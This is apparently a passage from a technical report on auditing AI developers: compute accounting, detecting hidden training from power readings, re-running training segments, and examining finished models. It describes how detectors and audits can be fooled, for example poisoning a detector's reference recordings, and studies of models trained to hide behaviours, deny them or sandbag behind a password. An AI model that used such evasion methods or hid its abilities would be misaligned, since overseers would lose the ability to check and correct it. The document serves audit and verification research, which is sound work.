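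A company could exploit this range by running its declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on hidden work. The total would still look normal for the declared work. The most it could hide is:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

We can apply the formula to one A100, which peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At the 38% utilisation declared in the accounting example, it performs about 119 trillion. The 1.09-picojoule range in energy per operation leaves 129 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 41 watts. If a hidden operation uses as little as 0.51 picojoules, those 170 watts could power about 334 trillion operations a second, or 1.07 times the chip's declared peak. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work can use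 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The formula also limits hidden work to what fits in the time the declared work leaves free, but here there is enough time.

The figure is 1.16 at the worst utilisation for the auditor. This is an upper limit, and a real cheat may not be able to combine all the favourable conditions. When Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of honest and cheating workloads with matching energy use, the cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

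The limit falls as the auditor learns more. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers it to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knows the chip's clock speed during the original work, which no deployable method provides. If the hidden work must use as much energy as the parts of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the limit is 0.071. A narrower estimate of idle power lowers it to 0.059. The gap in the accounting example is 0.02 of peak capacity, so even a limit of 0.059 is about three times too large to settle it.

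Power readings are better evidence about chips that the company lists as idle. These chips have no declared work to explain their power use, so by the same formula, hidden language-model work could go undetected only up to about 5% of peak speed, which is far slower than an ordinary training run. The measurements come from single chips of one type, using the chips' own energy counters. A meter on a building's supply would also include cooling and other loads.

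### Workload receipts and negative claims

In an ordinary job log, a missing job looks the same as idle time. *Workload receipts* would make the omission visible. A receipt is a signed record of one job that lists the chips used, the start and end times, the amount of computation, and hashes of the program and of the weights before and after the job. If the company must have a receipt for every hour of every chip, including idle hours, any hour without one counts as unexplained.

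Receipts can support a negative claim, such as that nobody used a cluster to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the list of chips is complete, the receipts cover all of the chips' time, and no set of receipts adds up to a forbidden run. Receipts include hashes of the weights so that auditors can check the last condition. A company could divide a run of 10^26 operations into ten jobs of 10^25, each starting from the checkpoint the previous job saved. Each receipt would look acceptable by itself, but the matching hashes would show that the jobs were one run.

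*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could produce such records. The chip would need meters for clock cycles or another measure of activity, as well as the built-in key that attestation requires. Petrie and colleagues propose that the separate processor beside each chip combine its signed records with those of other chips. This could produce a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, or that no model above a threshold was ever trained on a set of chips, without revealing the exact totals.

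Until such hardware exists, the company's scheduler would have to write the receipts. But an engineer who can log in to a machine directly may be able to start a job without the scheduler, and so without a receipt. The auditor can test for this by picking chip-hours at random and comparing their receipts with power or network readings that someone else controls.

Physical limits could also support some claims that something, such as a large training run, did not happen. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users, but not the gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) that chips exchange during a large training run. The auditor would need to inspect the cabling but not the company's code. The method would work only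 at sites used solely to serve models to users, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

### Where a run could escape the accounts

These calculations all depend on the chip count. If the company leaves a whole site off the list, its records for the other sites may still balance. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, since only a few companies make advanced chips and a secret data center may be hard to find. An auditor without government powers can do this on a smaller scale by comparing the inventory with purchase contracts, customs papers, insurance schedules and suppliers' delivery records. Satellite images can also help, though Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

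Rented chips are easier to overlook because they never appear among the company's assets. The auditor can find them in cloud providers' bills if the auditor sees every bill, including those paid by subsidiaries and contractors. Some arrangements produce no ordinary bill, such as an investor providing computing in exchange for shares. If the chips are abroad, the provider may be unwilling or legally unable to answer the auditor's questions. A company could reach 10^25 operations in 58 days with 5,000 chips of the kind in the example, running at 40% utilisation.

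Small fine-tuning runs can also escape detection because they use too little computation to show up in the totals. The Olmo team ran four jobs to train its model on example answers, and each took about 9,200 chip-hours. The 5% gap in the accounting example is 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 390 such jobs. A run of this size can still remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a claim about small runs needs other evidence, such as results from examining the finished model.

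Finally, a company may declare a job but misstate its purpose. If the log lists a training run as "customer inference", the chip-hours still add up, so there is no gap to investigate. The auditor then needs a way to tell what kind of work the chips were doing.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use a chip differently. In each step of training, the chip processes some data, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights, whereas inference leaves the weights unchanged. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this difference in the electric current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its supply cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished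 training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Updates were especially recognisable because the chip's power use dips during them, when it is mostly waiting for its memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. A classifier trained on three of the disguises nearly always caught the fourth, except when the fourth mixed ordinary inference with brief updates using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The classifier caught 48 to 88% of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. Small fine-tuning runs, which compute accounting also misses, are therefore the hardest training to recognise.

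Chips also report their own power use and temperature, so the auditor wouldn't need to install probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in which a classifier using such readings was about 98% accurate but caught only 43% of the best-disguised fine-tuning. A more serious problem is that the company's software collects these readings, so the company could replay old ones from an innocent job.

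#### Comparing work with its declaration

Another approach is to record what the declared work looks like on the company's own chips and raise an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this, and Kimpson (2026) tested it on one H200 with a small model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The detection program learned only from recordings of idle time and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

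Even this alarm rate would be hard to manage in a large data center. If it held for each of 100,000 chips, the auditor would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. The auditor would have to monitor a random sample of chips or respond only to alarms that lasted a long time. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from what was declared, and the program reacted the same way to scientific computing as to training.

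The reference recordings are the easiest part to attack. The program set its alarm level so that 5% of a set of reference recordings would exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 in that set, the level rose so far that the program missed all of the best-hidden training. It raised no extra alarms, so the auditor would have had no sign of the failure. Testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem either, because the program still detected ordinary training. The auditor should therefore watch the company make the reference recordings over several days, and test the program with work that closely resembles what a cheat would run.

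#### Readings from a whole building

A power meter on a building's supply would be easier to install than probes on individual chips, which are intrusive. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm in the power readings, even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

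The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection program still caught 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result. A company could also use batteries to smooth out the rhythm in its power draw, and some data centers may install them anyway to protect the grid.

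These results are for a building meant to run only inference, with one training run using most of the power. Kimpson and colleagues tested no share below 20%. Their simulated background already included small training runs that together took 5% of peak power, and the program treated them as normal, so it would probably miss the 5% gap in the accounting example. At a site where the company trains models openly, the program would also detect the declared run, and its output would not show whether there was a second, hidden run. There are no tests yet on a real data center of this kind.

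Network data could reveal more, because a training run has characteristic patterns of traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining those patterns with the number of chips involved and how steadily they run near full speed. Baker and colleagues propose devices that copy the traffic and check it against the declared work. They consider this promising for existing chips, but the devices and the analysis still need to be developed.

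### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about runs that don't appear in any record the auditor can access. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing and interviews among the methods that could start soonest, because neither needs new technology. They are mainly unsure how well these methods work against a company whose staff keep its secrets.

In an interview, the auditor can ask what the person worked on during the audit period, which clusters they used, and what people called the models. The auditor should ask before showing anyone the job list, so that the list does not shape the answers. The auditor can then use each project the person mentions as a starting point for the event-to-record test. People outside the research staff can also help. Someone in purchasing may remember renting extra chips, and an engineer on night duty may remember a cluster being busy when the log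 shows it idle. Interviewing people separately also lets the auditor compare their accounts.

One specific and confirmed account can refute a claim that no other run took place. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence for that claim, and its strength depends on how many people would have known. If 50 people knew of a secret run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. The real chances could be lower, because a company would pick people it trusted and they might influence one another. As AI agents take over more of the work of training models, fewer people may need to know.

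Protection and rewards are both meant to make each person more likely to speak. The contract can protect people through its terms on private contact and retaliation, and rewards can offset the damage to their careers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. An auditor has no fines to share, so a similar scheme for AI would need a regulator or an independent fund.

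Rewards may attract false reports, but a report of an undeclared run is relatively easy to test. The informant can give the cluster, the dates and perhaps the name of a checkpoint, and the auditor can check these details against power readings, bills and storage. The fund would pay only after the auditor had confirmed the run. If nobody comes forward, the audit report should state how many people the auditor interviewed, who chose them, and whether staff could contact the auditor without the company knowing.

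## Re-running sampled parts of a training run

Compute accounting can show that a declared job used about the right number of chip-hours, but not that it trained on the declared data with the declared code. An auditor who never saw the training can test whether the data and code were as declared by repeating parts of the run. The company supplies a training transcript, and the auditor picks short segments at random, reruns them, and compares the resulting weights with those the company saved.

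### From one checkpoint to the next

A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints in the transcript. To repeat one, the auditor needs the starting weights and optimizer state, the data in the order the company used it, the code at the commit the job ran, and the settings and random seeds for those steps. The auditor then compares the resulting weights with the company's next checkpoint.

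The company has to commit to the transcript before it learns which segments the auditor will pick. It can hash the checkpoints and the data order into a Merkle tree and give the auditor the root. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) propose drawing the segments with a random number that doesn't exist until after the commitment. They warn against revealing the draws gradually during a run, because a trainer who has seen the last draw can safely fabricate everything after it. The auditor should also use the hashes to check that each segment ends with the weights the next one starts from, and that the last segment ends with the model under audit. Otherwise the segments could be genuine but belong to a different run.

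Even honest re-runs often end with slightly different weights, so the auditor needs a definition of a match. Nguyen and colleagues use a relative error:

error = distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded final weights ÷ distance the re-run moved from the starting weights

The distance between two sets of weights is the straight-line distance between them, treating each weight as one coordinate. Suppose the re-run moves the weights by a distance of 10 and ends 0.2 away from the company's checkpoint. The error is then 0.2/10, or 2%. If the company had skipped the training and saved the same weights twice, the error would be 100%, because the re-run would end 10 away from the company's checkpoint. The auditor accepts a segment if its error is below a tolerance set in advance.

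### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the transcript of the 32-billion-weight Olmo run had 10,000 equal segments. Each would cover 69 updates and 550 million tokens, and would take about 78 chip-hours to repeat at the original speed. Re-running 300 of them would take 23,400 chip-hours, or about 23 hours on 1,024 chips. By the sampling formula, this would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment if 1% of the segments were falsified, but only a 3% chance if a single segment was.

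| Segments re-run | Share of the original computation | Chip-hours | Detection if 1 is false | Detection if 10 are false | Detection if 100 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 23,400 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 78,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 234,000 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that every false segment fails the comparison. If only one segment is false, the chance of detecting it equals the share of the run the auditor repeats, so 95% confidence would require repeating 95% of the training. A company may need only one false segment to hide something. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

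With longer segments, the auditor has to repeat more of the training. If the run is divided into 1,000 segments instead of 10,000, a continuous false stretch covering 1% of the run would occupy only about ten of them. The auditor would need to repeat about 260 segments, or 26% of the training, for a 95% chance of detecting it. But shorter segments need more storage. At 12 bytes per weight, including the optimizer state, each Olmo checkpoint would take 384 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 3.8 petabytes.

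Nguyen and colleagues tested sampling on models with up to 500,000 weights. In some runs, the trainer skipped the last 10% of the steps and made up the records. The formula predicts that at most 35% of these runs would pass a check of ten segments, but 31 to 49% passed in the experiments, depending on the type of model. In the group with the highest pass rate, nearly all the runs that passed did so because the sample happened to miss the skipped steps. Checking 29 segments would catch 95% of such runs.

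They also tried to detect the made-up records without re-running any training, using statistics such as the error and the size of the gradients at each step. None of their detectors did much better than chance, because the trainer had copied the statistics from genuine training and added a little noise. A normal-looking loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the training took place.

### Why honest re-runs differ

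Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a chip that keeps three significant digits has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

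Different types of chip add numbers in different orders because they have different memory speeds and divide the same calculation among different numbers of processing units. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, data order and random seed. They could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip, but the weights from different types differed more and more as training went on.

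To allow for this drift, the auditor sets a tolerance by repeating some segments known to be honest and measuring the errors. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the largest of these errors by ten. For their image classifier, whose calculations were not exactly repeatable even on one type of chip, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%, depending on the run they used to calibrate it. A loose tolerance can let false segments through. In one test, the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment, and the segment passed because its 58% error was below the 65% tolerance.

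#### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the drift. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Two chips' 64-bit results differ only in the last few digits, so they usually round to the same 32-bit number. Results close to a rounding boundary can still round differently, just as 0.4999 and 0.5001 round to the whole numbers 0 and 1. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these results, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

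With these records, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly across all three types of chip. The tests covered full training of an image model with 23 million weights and further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Because the match is exact, the auditor needs no tolerance and can compare hashes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step.

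The trainer can't tell in advance which records the auditor will need, so it has to keep far more than the auditor will use. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the compressed records for GPT-2 took up at least 18 megabytes per step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, records for Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens would fill about 190 petabytes, and Olmo has many more intermediate results per token than GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left it to future work to support training spread over many chips, so their method isn't yet an option for a frontier run.

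### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Segment re-running began as a way to settle who owned a model, for instance in a dispute over a stolen copy. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers log checkpoints and the data used between them, so that a verifier could repeat some of the steps to check that the developer had done the training. The scheme required no other change to the model or its training. Its security rested on the claim that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, but researchers later showed that adversaries could forge the logs of early schemes with less.

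Even without such forgeries, this standard would be too weak for an audit. A thief who claims to have trained a model wants to avoid the cost of training, but a company that hides its training data has already paid for one run and may be willing to pay for more.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) extended the idea from ownership disputes to enforcing rules on large training runs. In its design, transcripts would show how training produced the weight snapshots taken on the chips. An inspector could then read facts from a verified transcript, such as the total computation, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or whether the data included code for breaking into computers. This works only if repeating the training described in the transcript produces the snapshot and no other valid transcript could produce it.

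Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named the problem *proof-of-training-data* in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and separated two conditions. *Faithfulness* means that repeating the declared training gives the claimed checkpoints. *Uniqueness* means that nobody could in practice find a different dataset that gives the same model through honest training. Baker and colleagues adopted both conditions in 2025 for checking declared workloads under international agreements.

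Re-running part of a training run tests only faithfulness. To establish uniqueness, Choi and colleagues have the company calculate its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a number the company picks. The seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would give a completely different order, so the company couldn't substitute another dataset later and keep its checkpoints. A seed that someone chose directly, such as the 42 in the Olmo example, doesn't prevent this substitution. The method works only if the company adopts it before training starts.

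#### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues also looked for a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor can measure it for any piece of text:

memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on this text

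If the company's account is true, memorisation of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2 and in other language models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in larger models.

A related test puts an upper limit on the share of the declared data that the company could have skipped. The auditor measures how much the model's memorisation of each text changed during the segment and finds the level below which 10% of the held-out texts fall. Skipped data should behave like held-out data, so about 10% of it should also fall below that level. If only 4% of the declared data does, the company could have skipped at most 40% of it (4 ÷ 10). In experiments with GPT-2, this limit was close to zero for honestly trained segments and higher when the trainer had left out even 5% of the data.

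These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when they use 1% of the data, so an auditor can test every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones. But the tests can't detect extra data that the company doesn't declare, since the auditor doesn't know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. Re-running the segment exposed even an addition of only 5% programming code. The weights had also moved unusually far during that segment, which an auditor could use to choose which segments to re-run.

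The memorisation effect also appears to weaken near the end of training, when updates become smaller. This is a drawback because Redwood Research suggested checking that stage most closely.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Most of the work above measures a match by the distance between weights. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, found that this distance becomes a poor test as segments get longer, because differences build up even when the trainer is honest, and the auditor has to accept larger errors. In their tests, a dishonest trainer tried to make a model give chosen wrong answers while staying within the tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, no attempts succeeded when the auditor checked every update separately. With 100 updates per segment, 13% succeeded, and with 2,000, all did. Their version of the memorisation test stopped none of the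 attempts that succeeded without any check.

Their alternative still re-runs the segment, but then calculates the gradient twice on the same data, once from the re-run's final weights and once from the company's. It compares the two gradients number by number and checks the whole spread of differences, so that averaging doesn't mask a large change to a few weights. They set the limits using unmanipulated runs on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD chips. None of the attempted manipulations succeeded against this check, even with 2,000 updates per segment.

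Long segments also cut storage. For a modelled run of a million updates, keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 updates instead of after each one reduced the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Checking 5% of the segments added 14.3% overhead to training, partly because a committee of five repeats each check. These savings are for a much smaller job than frontier training, since the run adjusted only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. If a stretch covering 1% of the run were false, the sample of 25 out of 500 segments would have only about a 23% chance of including any of it. Su and colleagues rely on a financial deposit that a trainer loses if caught cheating, but AI audits have no equivalent penalty.

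An auditor who checks more segments should expect more false alarms. When Su and colleagues set their limits on one dataset and applied them to another, 1.1% of the honest segments failed. An auditor who re-ran 300 honest segments at that rate would get about three failures. Silent data corruption in the original run would also cause a mismatch. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed segment on other hardware and look at the company's fault records before alleging falsification.

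### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. For training, the statement would be that applying the declared update rule to the committed weights and data gives the next committed weights. The auditor could check every step this way without seeing the data or weights and without needing a cluster of chips.

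Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that took 22 minutes to prove one update of a 10-million-weight model on 16 images. Repeating that update with recorded rounding decisions took about 6 seconds. Proving Olmo's roughly 690,000 pretraining updates in sequence, at 22 minutes each, would take about 29 years, and Olmo has 3,200 times as many weights as that model.

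Proving only a small part of the training is faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only the training of the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a model. Each step took about 17 seconds to prove, or 31 seconds with twice as many added weights. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and a laptop could check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, the largest in these reports. That time counts only the parts of the calculation that the system covers. The system proves how the committed weights score on text that the auditor chooses after the commitment, so the company can't adjust the weights to suit the test. It doesn't cover the gradients or the weight updates, so it doesn't show which steps produced the weights.

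Even a proof of every update would cover only the data the company committed to. If the company had mislabelled a banned dataset, the proof would still be valid, and an auditor who saw only the proof could not detect the mislabelling.

### Where to repeat the work

To re-run a segment, the auditor needs the company's data, code and weights, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival governments. An auditor working inside a company could use the company's own cluster instead, but would then have to check that the software repeats the training rather than returning the stored checkpoint. The auditor can test this by changing some of the data in a segment without telling the company. If the result still matches the original checkpoint,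 something is wrong with the re-run.

The auditor may also lack suitable chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could rerun a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The auditor would then sample within that segment and could keep dividing it until the pieces were small enough to rerun independently. In the Olmo example, one update takes about 1.1 chip-hours, though the auditor would still need enough chips to hold the model.

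Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training data during training. The method of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply here, since the company can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. An auditor could use the logged attempts and scores to repeat only the weight updates, then rerun the graders on the same attempts. This would test the updates and the scores, but not whether the logged attempts came from the model at that point in its training.

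### What a matching re-run leaves open

Re-running can't reveal an undeclared run, which has no transcript to repeat. A match also doesn't show why the company took a step or whether the step followed the company's own rules. When Anthropic's scoring code had access to the model's reasoning by mistake, an exact re-run would have repeated the error and matched the next checkpoint. The auditor would have confirmed that the transcript was accurate, but would still have had to read the scoring code's inputs to find the breach. The auditor would then have needed other evidence, such as code reviews, messages between engineers or interviews, to tell whether the breach was a mistake or a deliberate decision.

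## Examining the finished model

Every training run changes a model's weights, whether or not the company recorded the run. The finished model is therefore evidence about its training, separate from the logs. An auditor needs that evidence most for small undeclared fine-tuning jobs, which both compute accounting and re-running the training miss. But working out a training history from a model is hard, and even auditors who can inspect its internals miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

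### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers use *auditing games* to measure how much auditors can find. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to identify that behaviour. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an early game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights (white-box access) and training data (outside-the-box access) found the hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API did not. Because the successful team had both kinds of access, the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

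*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for games of this kind. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

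The training that added the behaviours was on the scale of those small jobs. At eight conversations per update, 6,000 conversations take 750 updates, while pretraining the larger Olmo model took about 690,000 much larger updates.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools:

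| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue raw text | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the first words of the answer, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a second model supplying prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
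| Having it continue raw text, with a second model supplying prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, but hardly changed it on models that had learned from conversations. The best black-box tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on document-trained models, but lost most of its advantage on conversation-trained models that had the stronger training against admissions. An auditor who doesn't know how a company might have taught a behaviour therefore can't say how likely the search was to find it.

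Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a correct guess. In the detection formula, these failures lower the chance that the reader recognises a violation, though a stronger agent might do better.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent has to make ten guesses. Real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors under that uncertainty. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. The team that built the models trained two to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three honest models to have odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

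The auditors spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

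Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor can use this method more reliably to measure what a model can do than to accuse a company of hiding it.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate. The game may also have been unusually hard, since the people who built the models were trying to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues compare these builders to a malicious developer, a possibility auditors have to consider when the company itself is under suspicion.

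### Trading queries and computing power for access

Companies resist giving access to a model's internals more than they resist extra queries, so an auditor may want to know whether queries or computing power can replace access. Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power together. Their simulated auditor is a *probe*, a small neural network that learns an audit task from examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the score or probabilities behind that output, and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe, and ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

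The *fairness gap* in the first task is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring model would recommend. In the second task, the developer runs the model on a different input and passes off the response as the answer to the auditor's query. In the third, the probe has to detect whether a language model's reply is a lie.

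The table gives the error in the estimated gap for the first task. For the other two, it gives the *AUROC*, which is the chance that the probe rates a random bad response as more suspicious than a random honest one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries or transcripts | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
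| Estimate the fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, with probes of at least 10,000 weights | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect a swapped response | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not with outputs alone | Rarely helps |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

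Queries can replace access in the first task because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate the gap by sending half of n queries for each group and counting the positive predictions. If about half of the predictions are positive, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000.

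No number of queries helped with the second task when the probe received only yes-or-no predictions, because a swapped "yes" looks the same as a real one. Giving the probe the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may preserve information about the input that later layers lose.

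How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues had the developer choose a substitute input with the opposite prediction but similar confidence. When they instead chose the most similar input with the opposite prediction, the model's confidence was usually low, so the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly every swap.

This task is the closest of the three to auditing a log of a model's responses. A log that contains only inputs and final answers can't show that the model gave each answer to the input beside it. Logging the probabilities and some activations too would make a swapped answer harder to hide. An auditor with the weights can also rerun a sample of the logged inputs and compare the answers, allowing for any randomness in the model's outputs.

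In the lie-detection task, access to the model and training data could partly replace each other. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers had an average AUROC of 0.90. Probes with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. The need for access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model.

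These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive the user. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. For one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself, so an auditor can't assume a lie detector will work on a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

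The first two tasks used very small models with only five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to frontier systems. Other methods might do better than these probes with the same resources. The reasons for the results should carry over better. An auditor can measure an average of outputs from the outputs alone, but can't tell from them where they came from.

### The dispute over minimum access

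Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on factors like the settings and starting weights, so an auditor who has only the data or the code can't tell how the finished model behaves. With black-box access, the auditor can query the model itself, including about situations that haven't come up yet. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and the same tests work on different systems.

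Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the problem. With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

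The two positions are partly compatible, because a minimum doesn't have to be sufficient. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their example is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, part of its ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally spread emotional posts. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor would have needed the formula to see the weighting directly, because testing the feed could have shown only the weighting's effects.

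The sources disagree more about how far auditors can trust the model's outputs. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The swapped-response experiment, which Cen helped design, shows that this is true only if the developer passes on the model's real responses. The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use.

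The best tools in AuditBench didn't need activations, but they needed more control over the prompt than a chat interface gives. A contract that promises black-box access should therefore state whether the auditor can write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue raw text.

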